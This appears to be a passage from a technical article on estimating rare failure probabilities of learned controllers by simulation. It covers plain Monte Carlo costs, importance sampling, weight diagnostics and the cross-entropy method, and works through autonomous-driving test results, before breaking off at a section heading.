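# Estimating small failure probabilities of learned controllers by simulation

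## The failure probability and why ordinary testing cannot measure it

A learned controller is a program, produced by machine learning rather than written by hand, that turns observations into actions. Examples include neural networks that steer a car from camera images or keep a legged robot upright. Anyone who plans to use such a program for something dangerous needs to know how often it will fail, and a good controller may fail only once in a million runs or less often. Ordinary testing gives almost no information about a rate that low, because nearly every test ends without a failure. Rare-event simulation is a family of statistical methods for estimating such small probabilities in a simulator. Testers bias the simulated runs towards failures, then correct the count for that bias using a model of how often each situation occurs in real use.

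### The quantity to estimate

In one run of a motorway simulation, the simulator moves a car and a handful of other vehicles along a couple of kilometres of road. The input x is everything the simulator draws at random for that run: the starting positions and speeds, the weather, the sensor noise, and the habits of the other drivers. x fully determines the run, and the simulator returns a safety score f(x), which is low for dangerous runs.

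O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, scored each run by its minimum time-to-collision. Time-to-collision is the time until the car would hit another vehicle if both kept their present speed and heading, and the score f(x) is its smallest value during the run. A run counts as a failure when f(x) ≤ γ, where γ is a threshold the testers choose. The failure set F contains every input x for which this happens.

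How often failures come up depends on how often each input comes up. Testers describe this with an input model, P0, which is a probability distribution over inputs. Usually it is a generative model that they have fitted to recorded traffic and from which the simulator can draw. The failure probability is then

p = P0(f(X) ≤ γ),

where X is a random draw from P0. In other words, p is the share of runs that would fail in an endless series of runs on inputs from P0.

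Since p is a probability per run, it means little without the length of a run. It also depends on the choice of f and γ. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time-to-collision from the centre of the tested car, which gives sideswipes lower scores than front or rear-end collisions, so sideswipes were frequent among their most dangerous runs. For aircraft, a failure can be a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment, and the score can be the margin by which a flight avoids this.

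### Why the existence of a failure settles little in traffic

Estimating p is one of several things a tester might want to do. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates it from falsification, the search for any single input on which the controller fails, and from the search for the most likely such input. All three can treat the controller as a black box, because the tester only needs to feed in inputs and observe outcomes. Formal verification instead aims to prove mathematically that no input in a stated domain leads to a failure, and it usually requires a full description of the system. The recent textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, distinguishes falsification, probability estimation and formal methods in much the same way.

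Falsification is useful for debugging because engineers can replay the failure, repair the controller, or add the case to its training data. But as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out, the search tends to converge on one failure, such as the most severe, and leave the rest of the failure set unexplored. It also does not measure how often failures occur, since it counts a crash that needs four simultaneous coincidences the same as a crash that needs one careless lane change.

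A proof of safety would be better than any estimate, because it would hold however often each input occurs. But such proofs are hard to obtain, partly for computational reasons. Corso and colleagues note that verifiers can handle small neural networks, but networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large. O'Kelly and colleagues add that a car combines continuous motion with discrete decisions, and that exhaustive verification of such systems is largely undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

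Deciding what to prove is another obstacle, and faster verifiers would not remove it. O'Kelly and colleagues imagine a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. Whether that is correct behaviour depends on who else was near the junction and on whether the specification's writer anticipated such a case. The simpler property "this car never crashes" is false, because other drivers can cause crashes that no driving policy could avoid. One can exclude crashes that are someone else's fault, but the proof then depends on a contestable definition of fault.

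For a car in open traffic, everybody knows before testing starts that failures exist. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, give this as the main reason to estimate the failure probability instead. If one controller fails in one run in a thousand and another in one run in ten million, a falsifier and a verifier would return the same verdict on both, "failures exist", but a regulator would care a great deal about the difference. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) observes that estimating the failure probability also produces a collection of failures, from which the likeliest can be picked. Verification keeps one advantage, because a proof about a component still holds when traffic changes and an estimate may not.

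### What plain Monte Carlo costs

The obvious way to estimate p is plain Monte Carlo simulation, which draws N inputs independently from P0, runs the simulator on each, and divides the number of failures by N. The estimate equals p on average, but any single estimate can be far from p.

Each run contributes a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, and a variable of that kind has variance p(1 − p). The average of N independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/N, so its standard error is the square root of that. A standard error of 0.0001 sounds small, but it is useless if p is 0.000001, so the sensible yardstick is the relative error, the standard error divided by p:

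relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)).

For small p the numerator is practically 1, and what remains is one over the square root of Np. Now Np is just the expected number of failures in the sample. To get a relative error of 10% a tester therefore needs to see about 100 failures, whatever p is, and the whole cost lies in waiting for them. With p = 10⁻⁶, that takes

N ≈ 1/(p × 0.1²) = 1/(10⁻⁶ × 0.01) = 10⁸ runs.

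Halving the relative error takes four times as many runs. The plain Monte Carlo baselines of O'Kelly and colleagues behave as the formula predicts. At their strictest threshold, 100,000 runs gave an estimate of 20 in a million with a standard error of 14 in a million, which corresponds to two failures. With 1.3 million runs, the estimate was 12.4 in a million with a standard error of 3.1 in a million, which corresponds to about sixteen failures and a relative error of one quarter.

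If a run takes ten seconds of computing, 10⁸ runs take about 32 years on one processor, or twelve days on a thousand. A rich company could do this once, but it would have to repeat the runs after every change to the controller, and a controller ten times safer would need ten times as many. Sinha and colleagues point out that the better the agent, the harder it is to estimate its failure probability with any confidence.

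### A clean record

The formula breaks down in the commonest case of all, where the tester runs N simulations and sees no failure. The estimate is then zero, and so is its calculated standard error, which is absurd. What a clean record does support is an upper bound. If the failure probability is p, the chance that N independent runs all pass is (1 − p)^N. Set this to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

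If N independent runs produce no failures, 3/N is a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability p, because if p were higher, there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A million runs without a failure therefore support the claim that p is below three in a million, and it takes three million such runs to support a claim of one in a million.

This takes about one-thirtieth as many runs as a 10% estimate, but a controller whose failure probability is one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing three million runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a failure probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, nearly thirty times lower than the one in a million being claimed. If a single run fails, the tester has to go back to estimating the probability by counting failures.

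A clean test record can be badly misleading unless it covers millions of runs. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a controller to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 10,000 new episodes, which most people would think generous, would have had a 91% chance of showing no falls. A tester would need about 330,000 episodes, more than were used in training, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

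### Miles on the road

The same arithmetic applies to test driving, with a mile in place of a run. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, calculates how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it is as safe as American human drivers. The benchmark rates for human drivers are 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The years in the table assume 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

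| What the driving should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate itself to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
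| Rate below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detection) | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The 275 million miles comes from the 3/N rule, as three divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The 8.8 billion miles is the distance over which one expects 96 deaths. This is close to the 100 failures above because a 95% interval of plus or minus 20% corresponds to a standard error of about 10%. If the fleet were only 5% safer than people, showing it would take 215 billion miles. The benchmark has changed little since; *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human fatal crash rate of around 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014.

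When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It also reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, a statistically significant difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate therefore rests on about 64 crashes, enough to estimate it with a relative error near 12%.

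The RAND figures for injuries now look too pessimistic, mainly because they assumed a modest improvement, and a large one can be detected in far fewer miles. The figures for deaths have held up, and Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to detect a significant difference in fatalities. Waymo's evidence also became available only after the cars were in service, and it pools many software releases because splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics, so it is of limited help to a developer deciding about next month's software.

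Simulated miles are cheaper and safer than road miles, but plain Monte Carlo needs just as many of them. At the rate of deaths per mile in human driving, a two-kilometre run would end in a death with probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, and estimating that probability to within 10% would take about seven billion runs.

### Three gaps between the estimate and the real risk

Suppose somebody paid for them. The result would still be an estimate of the model risk, P0(F), while the passengers face the real risk, P(F). Here P is the operating distribution, the real and unknown distribution of inputs that the car will meet in use. There is a further complication. So far F has stood for the inputs that fail in the simulator, as though the simulator always computed the right outcome. Where it does not, let F stand for the inputs on which the real car would fail, and F_sim for those that fail in simulation.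 With p̂ for the estimate, the total error splits into three parts:

p̂ − P(F) = [p̂ − P0(F_sim)] + [P0(F_sim) − P0(F)] + [P0(F) − P(F)].

The brackets are, in order, the sampling error, the simulator error and the model error. Sampling error comes from running finitely many simulations, and the formulas above describe it. Simulator error occurs when the simulator gives the wrong outcome for a given input, for example because the simulated tyres grip where real ones would slide, or because the rendered image lacks the glare that would blind a real camera. Model error occurs when P0 assigns the wrong frequencies to inputs. For example, P0 may make abrupt cut-ins too rare even if the simulator reproduces each one perfectly. If the simulator is exact, F_sim and F are the same, so the middle bracket is zero and the sampling error is the difference between the estimate and the model risk.

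Running more simulations reduces sampling error but not the error from an inaccurate input model. Suppose every failure involves an abrupt cut-in, and such cut-ins are ten times as common on the road as in the input model. If the failure probability is 10⁻⁶ under the model, it is 10⁻⁵ on the road. After 10⁸ runs, the tester reports 10⁻⁶, give or take 10%. After 10¹⁰ runs, the margin is 1%, but the estimate is still ten times too low. The confidence interval does not include this error because it accounts only for sampling error.

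O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that p is meaningful only insofar as one can estimate P0. They add that a search under a faulty P0 can still find dangerous situations, which is useful for debugging but does not correct the estimate of p. Sinha and colleagues assume that P0 is known, so every failure lies inside the modelled domain by definition. Rare-event methods make the same assumption and aim to reduce the sampling error. They draw inputs from a distribution that produces more failures and multiply each failure by an importance weight, the ratio of its likelihood under P0 to its likelihood under the sampling distribution.

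## Likelihood and importance weights

Statisticians call this kind of correction importance sampling. The tester draws N inputs from a proposal distribution q and averages their weights, counting every run that passes as zero:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ 1_F(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), with w(x) = p0(x)/q(x).

Here p0(x) and q(x) are the likelihoods of the input x under the input model P0 and the proposal q, and 1_F(x) is 1 if x lies in the failure set F and 0 otherwise. If a particular cut-in is a thousand times as likely under q as under P0, a crash in that run counts as a thousandth of a failure. When q equals P0, every weight is 1 and the formula is plain Monte Carlo.

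### Why the weighted average is correct

The mean of a quantity under q is the integral of that quantity times q(x). For one term of the sum, assuming an exact simulator, this is

E_q[1_F(X) w(X)] = ∫ 1_F(x) · (p0(x)/q(x)) · q(x) dx.

The q(x) in the denominator of the weight cancels the q(x) that describes the draws, which leaves

∫ 1_F(x) p0(x) dx = ∫_F p0(x) dx = P0(F).

Every term has this mean, so the average of N terms has it too, whatever N is. In other words, the estimator is unbiased.

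The cancellation works only where q(x) is above zero, because an input that q never produces contributes nothing to the estimate. Biondini (2015) states in *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling* that q must be positive wherever p0 is positive inside F. It may be zero outside F. If q is zero on some part M of F, the estimate converges to P0(F) − P0(M), so it is too low by the probability of the failures that the sampler cannot reach.

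Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, point out this mistake in an earlier proposal for systems with normally distributed noise. That proposal approximated the edge of the failure set with a parabola and drew inputs only from beyond it. The sampler therefore misses any failures on the near side, which biases the estimate. Li and colleagues added a second branch that draws from the near side.

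### The zero-variance proposal

Many proposals satisfy the covering condition, and they differ in how much the estimate scatters. Its variance is

Var(p̂) = (1/N) [∫_F p0(x)²/q(x) dx − p²].

The scatter comes from the terms being unequal: some are zero because the run passed, and the others differ because their weights differ. To remove it completely, every draw must fail and every weight must be the same. Equal weights mean that q is proportional to p0 on F, and since a density must integrate to 1, the only candidate is

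q*(x) = p0(x)/p for x in F, and 0 elsewhere.

Every weight is then p0(x)/q*(x) = p, so a single draw from q* gives the exact failure probability, as Renganathan and Booth (2026) note in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*. The density q* is the input model conditioned on failure, which is the distribution of inputs among the failed runs of an endless plain Monte Carlo test.

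The formula for q* contains p, the number the tester wants to know. O'Kelly and colleagues call sampling from q* de facto impossible for this reason. A tester can technically draw from q* by running plain Monte Carlo and keeping only the failures, but each draw takes 1/p runs on average, and its weight is still unknown. The tester could learn a good deal from a thousand such failures about how the controller fails, but couldn't estimate p without knowing how many runs it took to find them. Practical methods instead use a q that resembles q* and has a density the tester can compute.

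### An example at five standard deviations

Let the input x be a single number drawn from the standard normal distribution, and let the controller fail when x is above 5. The failure probability is p = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, and plain Monte Carlo needs about 3.5 × 10⁸ draws for a relative error of 10%.

Now draw from a normal distribution centred on 5, with the same standard deviation of 1. About half the draws fail. The constants in the two densities cancel, and the weight is

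w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 5)²/2) = exp(12.5 − 5x).

A failure at x = 5 has a weight of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ and one at x = 6 has a weight of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. To find the scatter, put this weight into the integral in the variance formula and complete the square:

∫_F p0(x) w(x) dx = e²⁵ · P0(X > 10) = 5.49 × 10⁻¹³.

Dividing by p² gives 6.68, and subtracting 1 gives 5.68, the squared relative error of a single draw. For a relative error of 10%, the tester needs 5.68/0.1², or about 570 draws, roughly 600,000 times fewer than before. The same calculation for other proposals gives the following.

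| Proposal q | Draws for 10% relative error |
|---|---|
| Standard normal (plain Monte Carlo) | 350 million |
| Normal centred on 2, standard deviation 1 | 85,000 |
| Normal centred on 5, standard deviation 1 | 570 |
| Normal centred on 8, standard deviation 1 | 46,000 |
| Normal centred on 0, standard deviation 5 | 5,500 |
| Exponential, starting at 5, with mean 5.2 | 1 |

*Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2018), a set of lectures on simulation, includes the exponential proposal among its examples. The proposal does so well because it is nearly q*. Every draw is a failure, and the normal density falls off almost exponentially beyond 5. An estimate from one draw has a relative error of about 7%.

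Biondini's discrete example is the chance of getting at least 85 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, which is 2.4 × 10⁻¹³. Plain simulation would need over 10¹⁴ series of 100 tosses to estimate this with a relative error of 10%. A few hundred series are enough if the simulated coin lands heads 85% of the time and the results are weighted to correct for the bias. A bias of 85% works best because, when there are at least 85 heads, the most likely number is exactly 85.

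Centring the proposal on the most likely failing input is the standard method, but it gets slowly worse as failures get rarer. When the threshold is 10, a normal centred on 10 needs about 1,200 draws, roughly twice as many as a normal centred on 5 needs when the threshold is 5. Li and colleagues prove that, in general, the relative error for a fixed number of draws grows like ε^(−1/4) as the noise variance ε shrinks. They also construct a proposal with an exponential shape beyond the edge of the failure set, as in the last row of the table, and its relative error shrinks as ε does. They tried several samplers on a small noisy system with 4,000 random inputs, where the rarest event had a probability of 5 × 10⁻²⁰³.

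### A poor proposal and a wrong likelihood

With enough runs, every proposal in the table gives the same estimate, 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. Centring q on 8 requires about eighty times as many runs as centring it on 5. As long as q covers the failure set, a poor choice of q only increases the number of runs needed.

The error can be large, though, and hard to notice. Of 570 draws centred on 8, only about three fall between 5 and 5.5, where 93% of the failure probability lies, so an early estimate is usually too low. The worst case is a q with thinner tails than p0, because the weights then have no upper limit and the variance can be infinite even though the estimator is unbiased. Owen gives the example of a normal proposal for an input that follows the heavier-tailed Student t distribution.

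He also describes a safeguard called the defensive mixture, in which the tester takes some of the draws, say one in ten, from P0 itself. Then q(x) is never below p0(x)/10, so no weight can exceed 10, and the tester needs at most about ten times as many draws as with plain Monte Carlo. In the normal example, the safeguard raises the number of draws needed only from 570 to about 640.

A better proposal cannot correct a wrong likelihood, because the estimator contains only q, p0 and the outcomes of the runs, not the operating distribution P. If the weights use p0, the estimate converges to P0(F) whatever P is, and a better proposal only brings it closer to that value. Suppose the real inputs have a standard deviation of 1.1, where the input model has 1. The real risk is then 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, nearly ten times the model risk. A million draws centred on 5 would still estimate the model risk, 2.87 ×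 10⁻⁷, with a relative error of a quarter of one per cent.

The outcome of a run depends on x and not on how likely x is, so a tester who later obtains a better input model can keep the old runs and recompute their weights. Owen calls this a what-if simulation and warns that it works poorly when the new distribution is far from the one that produced the draws.

### Which methods need a likelihood

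Plain Monte Carlo can estimate a failure probability using only a generator that produces inputs in the right proportions. It doesn't need a formula that returns the likelihood of any given input. The Stanford AI Lab, in an overview of black-box safety validation, describes the task as depending on knowledge of p(x), which could mean having either the formula or just the generator. Renganathan and Booth assume a known input density from the start.

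Some methods that are much faster than plain Monte Carlo also need only draws from P0, not values of its density p0. Suppose the tester draws inputs from P0 and keeps each with a probability a(x) that the tester chooses, higher for inputs that look dangerous. The kept inputs have density q(x) = a(x)p0(x)/Z, where Z is the average of a(x) under P0. Their weight is p0(x)/q(x) = Z/a(x), which the tester can compute without evaluating p0. The tester can estimate Z by averaging a(x) over many draws from P0, without running the simulator on any of them. Uesato and colleagues sample this way, using a learned failure predictor for a(x).

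Many generative models turn random numbers z, whose density is known, into an input x. Another way to avoid the problem is therefore to bias z instead of x. The tester can then compute the weight from the original and biased densities of z, even if the density of x cannot be computed.

In other cases the tester knows p0 only up to a constant factor, because the integral that normalises it is too hard to compute. The ordinary importance sampling estimate is then wrong by that factor. In the normal example, leaving the factor 1/√(2π) out of p0 but keeping it in the proposal density makes the estimate about 2.5 times too high. Self-normalised importance sampling avoids this by dividing the total weight of the failures by the total weight of all draws, so the constant cancels.

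With self-normalised weights, q has to cover the ordinary inputs as well as the failures, because both contribute to the denominator. A normal centred on 5 almost never produces inputs near 0. Taking half the draws from the standard normal and half from the normal centred on 5 solves this, and about 1,500 draws then give a relative error of 10%. No proposal can make the estimate exact. Owen notes that the best self-normalised proposal puts only half its draws in the failure set, and his bound on the variance implies that a 10% relative error on any rare failure takes at least 400 draws.

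Markov chain Monte Carlo also works with an unnormalised density. In the Metropolis method, its most common version, the sampler proposes a small change to the current input and accepts or rejects it according to the ratio of the two likelihoods, in which the normalising constant cancels. If the sampler also rejects every input on which the controller does not fail, it eventually produces failures in their correct relative proportions. Estimating p still requires a further step, for the same reason as with draws from q*.

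| Method | What it needs from the input model | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | Samples only | Very many runs |
| Keeping draws from P0 with a chosen probability | Samples only | A guide to which inputs are dangerous |
| Splitting, which copies runs that come close to failure | Samples only | A simulator that can resume a run with fresh randomness |
| Metropolis sampling of failures | Unnormalised density | A separate way to obtain p |
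| Self-normalised importance sampling | Unnormalised density | A q that covers ordinary inputs as well as failures |
| Ordinary importance sampling | Exact ratio p0(x)/q(x) | A q that covers the failure set |
| Gradient search for the likeliest failure, then a shifted proposal | Exact ratio and gradient of log p0 | Gradient of the safety score |
| Gradient-guided Markov chain Monte Carlo | Gradient of log p0, usually with the unnormalised density | Gradient of the safety score |

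For normally distributed inputs, the gradient of log p0 is trivial to compute. The gradient of the safety score is harder because it must be computed through the simulator and the controller. Renganathan and Booth note that the classical reliability methods used in structural engineering often need second derivatives too, which can be prohibitive. Li and colleagues describe gradient-free alternatives as robust, but usually with weaker efficiency guarantees than gradient-based methods.

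Several of these methods therefore do not need an accurate likelihood function, though all of them need an accurate distribution of inputs. If a generator is good but the approximation to its density is poor, methods that use only samples still converge to P0(F), while importance sampling converges to the probability that the approximate density assigns to F.

Averaging the weights is a partial check that needs no extra simulation. If q covers everything that P0 can produce, the weights of all draws, including passes, should average 1. With enough draws, this check will detect a missing constant, but not a density that has the wrong shape and still integrates to 1.

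### Weight degeneracy and effective sample size

Even with a correct likelihood, importance sampling becomes unreliable when a few draws have most of the weight, a problem called weight degeneracy. Owen illustrates this by estimating the probability that a software project of ten tasks with random durations takes more than 70 days. His first proposal made all ten tasks four times as long on average, and one of the 10,000 draws had 43% of the total weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date, and increased the number of draws to 200,000. The estimate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of about 1%, and the variance was about 1,200 times smaller than with plain Monte Carlo.

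The first attempt failed because it biased inputs that hardly mattered. When the inputs are independent, the weight of a draw is a product with one factor for each input, and every biased input adds scatter to that product, even if it has no effect on failure. In the normal example, the proposal that widens the standard deviation to 5 needs 5,500 draws. If the simulation has further normal inputs that play no part in the failure, and the tester widens those as well, each one multiplies the squared weights by 25/7 on average, or about 3.6. With nine such inputs, the method is worse than plain Monte Carlo. Biondini warns against widening the variance in high dimensions for this reason and prefers shifting the mean, though a shift in irrelevant directions does similar damage. Long products of likelihoods also cause numerical problems, so O'Kelly and colleagues compute them as sums of logarithms.

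In general, the number of draws needed is roughly the exponential of the relative entropy between q* and q, which is the average of log(q*(x)/q(x)) over draws from q*. For plain Monte Carlo this exponential is exactly 1/p, or 3.5 million in the normal example; for the normal centred on 5 it is about 5. With that many draws an estimate only begins to be useful, and reducing the error to 10% takes about a hundred times as many. *Adaptive Reduced Multilevel Splitting* (2023) uses the same exponential to measure computational effort and describes a wide gap between target and proposal as typical in high dimension.

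Testers usually look for degeneracy with the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The ESS is N when all N weights are equal and 1 when one draw has all the weight. It is usually interpreted as the number of draws from P0 that would be as useful as the N weighted draws.

For rare failures the ESS can be badly misleading, because it ignores which runs failed. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) gives the simplest case. If q equals P0, every weight is 1 and the ESS is N. As the failure becomes rarer, the relative error grows without limit while the ESS stays at N. The ESS can also be low when the estimate is good. For 570 draws from the normal centred on 5, it is typically below ten, because a few draws far below the threshold have enormous weights. Those draws all pass, so they contribute nothing to the estimate, which has a relative error of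 only 10%.

Elvira and colleagues propose including the quantity of interest in the formula. For a failure probability, that means summing over the failures only:

ESS_F = (Σ_F wᵢ)² / Σ_F wᵢ².

This version gives the estimated relative error directly, as √(1/ESS_F − 1/N). In plain Monte Carlo, ESS_F is the number of failures, and the formula reduces to the one for counting them. In the example, ESS_F is about 85 for 570 draws, which again gives a relative error of 10%. For a rare failure, ESS_F is roughly the number of failures that plain Monte Carlo would need for the same accuracy.

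Both versions of the effective sample size are calculated from the sampled weights. Neither can fall below 1 if any weight is positive, so neither reaches zero even when the variance is infinite. As a further check, *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, to the largest weights. It treats the ordinary effective sample size as unreliable when the fitted shape parameter is above 1/2, the point beyond which the variance is infinite.

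None of these diagnostics can detect failures that were never sampled. Suppose the controller in the example also fails when x is below −5, which doubles the failure probability. The normal centred on 5 has positive density there, so the estimator is still unbiased, but it produces such an input only about once in 10²³ draws. After 570 draws, ESS_F would still be about 85 and the calculated relative error 10%, but the estimate would be half the true value.

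## Learning which inputs to test

Choosing a proposal was easy in the one-dimensional example because the failure set was every x above 5. A simulated motorway has hundreds of inputs, and nobody knows beforehand which of them matter or which way to shift them. Testers can use the results of early runs to choose the inputs for later ones, a method called adaptive importance sampling.

### The cross-entropy method

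The classic version is Reuven Rubinstein's cross-entropy method. The tester chooses a family of proposals q_θ that differ only in their parameters θ, for example all normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The aim is to find the member closest to q*, the distribution of inputs among failed runs. "Closest" means having the smallest relative entropy, the quantity whose exponential roughly gives the number of draws an estimate needs. It has two terms:

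E_q*[log q*(X)] − E_q*[log q_θ(X)].

Only the second term depends on θ, so the best θ makes E_q*[log q_θ(X)] as large as possible. Since q* equals p0/p on the failure set, that expectation is

(1/p) ∫_F p0(x) log q_θ(x) dx.

The unknown p multiplies the whole integral and so has no effect on which θ is best. That is how the method avoids the obstacle that makes q* itself unusable. The tester can estimate the integral by importance sampling, using draws xᵢ from any earlier proposal q_k, and then choose θ to maximise

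Σ 1_F(xᵢ) · (p0(xᵢ)/q_k(xᵢ)) · log q_θ(xᵢ).

This is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting, except that it uses only the failures and gives each one its importance weight. If the proposals are normal distributions with a fixed standard deviation, the new centre is the weighted average of the failing inputs.

At the start there are usually no failures to fit. The method therefore begins with an easier threshold and lowers it round by round:

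1. Draw N inputs from the current proposal (in the first round, P0) and simulate them.
2. Find the ρ-quantile of the scores, which is the score that cuts off the worst fraction ρ of the runs. Use it as a temporary threshold γ_k, unless it is already below γ, in which case use γ.
3. Give every run with f(x) ≤ γ_k its importance weight relative to P0.
4. Refit the proposal to these weighted runs.
5. Repeat with the new proposal, and stop once a round has used γ itself.

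The tester then draws a fresh sample from the final proposal and computes the usual weighted estimate.

With a very large sample, the method would give the following figures on the five-standard-deviation example when ρ is 10% and only the centre of the proposal can move.

| Round | Proposal centred on | Worst tenth of draws lies above | Threshold used | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.76 |
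| 2 | 1.76 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 6.08 | 5 | 5.19 |

Without the weights in step 3, the refit would not account for how unlikely inputs are under P0, so further rounds would keep moving the centre past 5.19 towards ever more extreme inputs.

With 1,000 draws per round, learning the proposal takes 4,000 runs. Estimating p to within 10% then takes about 570 more. The total is about 4,570 runs, compared with 350 million for plain simulation, and nearly nine-tenths of those runs are used for learning. A smaller ρ would need fewer rounds, but each refit would use fewer runs and could overfit them. O'Kelly and colleagues recommend values between 1% and 20%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the method outside vehicles and robots, to measure rare errors of language models.

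### Six cars on Interstate 80

O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to a driving problem with a far larger input. Their simulator reproduces about two kilometres of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, with six cars, one of them the car under test. For each car, the input contains its position along the road, sideways offset within the lane, heading and initial speed (10 to 20 metres per second). The input also contains 404 weights from the last layer of the neural network that drives the other five cars, which the researchers had trained to imitate recorded traffic. Each draw of these weights slightly changes how those cars drive. The input has 428 numbers in total, though the paper gives the dimension as about 500.

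The researchers tested two controllers. One relies mainly on lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. The other steers from rendered camera images and uses lidar only for the throttle. Simulations with images ran about 15 times slower, so they tuned the method on the lidar controller first.

They also put tight limits on the search. The proposal could reshape the distributions of positions, headings and speeds within set bounds, but could shift the mean of each network weight by at most 0.01. They did this partly because likelihood ratios in hundreds of dimensions easily become unstable, and partly because a large shift in the weights could produce drivers who no longer behave like people.

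For the lidar controller, learning took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs each. The researchers kept the proposal from the round with the lowest ρ-quantile, which worked better than keeping the last one. The learned proposal was easy to interpret. It placed the other cars to box in the tested car, made the cars behind it 20% faster, and made lane changes and hard braking more common.

Drawing from this proposal produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous runs as plain Monte Carlo. It reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of 2 to 16, depending on the threshold. For the camera controller, 20 rounds of 1,000 runs were enough to learn a proposal that produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs. The researchers report 2 to 20 times as many across all their experiments.

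These gains are useful but very small compared with the 600,000-fold saving in the one-dimensional example. The limits on the search probably explain part of the difference, because a proposal that must stay close to P0 cannot produce failures much more often than P0 does.

### The cost of learning the proposal

The paper's estimates for the lidar controller allow a closer look. The table gives failures per million runs, with standard errors.

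| Threshold γ (seconds) | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Plain, 100,000 runs | Weighted, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

At 0.14 seconds, the weighted estimate is 60% higher than the estimate from 1.3 million plain runs. The gap is smaller than its standard error, so the two estimates are compatible. The weighted estimate isn't very precise, with a relative error of 45%, about what plain Monte Carlo gives after five failures.

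With 100,000 runs, the standard error was 14.1 per million for plain runs and 8.9 for weighted ones, which implies that weighting reduced the variance by a factor of 2.5. But the 14.1 is based on only two failures. If the true rate is 12.4 per million, as the longest test suggests, the standard error for 100,000 plain runs is 11.1 and the factor is about 1.6, so one weighted run was as informative as about 1.6 plain ones. At the other thresholds, the published errors imply factors of 4.4, 1.5 and 0.9. At the threshold with a factor of 0.9, weighting made the estimate slightly less precise.

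The comparison also leaves out the 500,000 runs used to learn the proposal. If the researchers had used all 600,000 runs for plain Monte Carlo, the standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the weighted estimate. The plain estimates would also have been more precise at the other three thresholds.

The method worked better on the camera controller. Learning took 20,000 runs and estimation took 50,000. The published errors imply that the method reduced variance by a factor of 4 to 8 at three of the four thresholds, which saves more runs than the learning used. At the fourth, the weighted estimate was again less precise than the unweighted one.

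The weighted estimates may also be too low. They are below the plain ones at seven of the eight thresholds, taking the longest plain test as the comparison for the lidar controller. At 0.19 seconds the weighted lidar estimate is 19% below the estimate from that test, a gap of 2.5 standard errors. For the camera controller at 0.24 seconds, the weighted estimate is 190 ± 31 per million and the plain one is 432 ± 90, also a gap of 2.5 standard errors. Estimates at neighbouring thresholds share the same runs, so these seven results are weaker evidence than seven independent ones would be. Still, a proposal that rarely visits part of the failure set would be expected to produce this pattern. O'Kelly and colleagues describe the weighted camera estimates as better calibrated, but checking this would require a much longer plain test of that controller.

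### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

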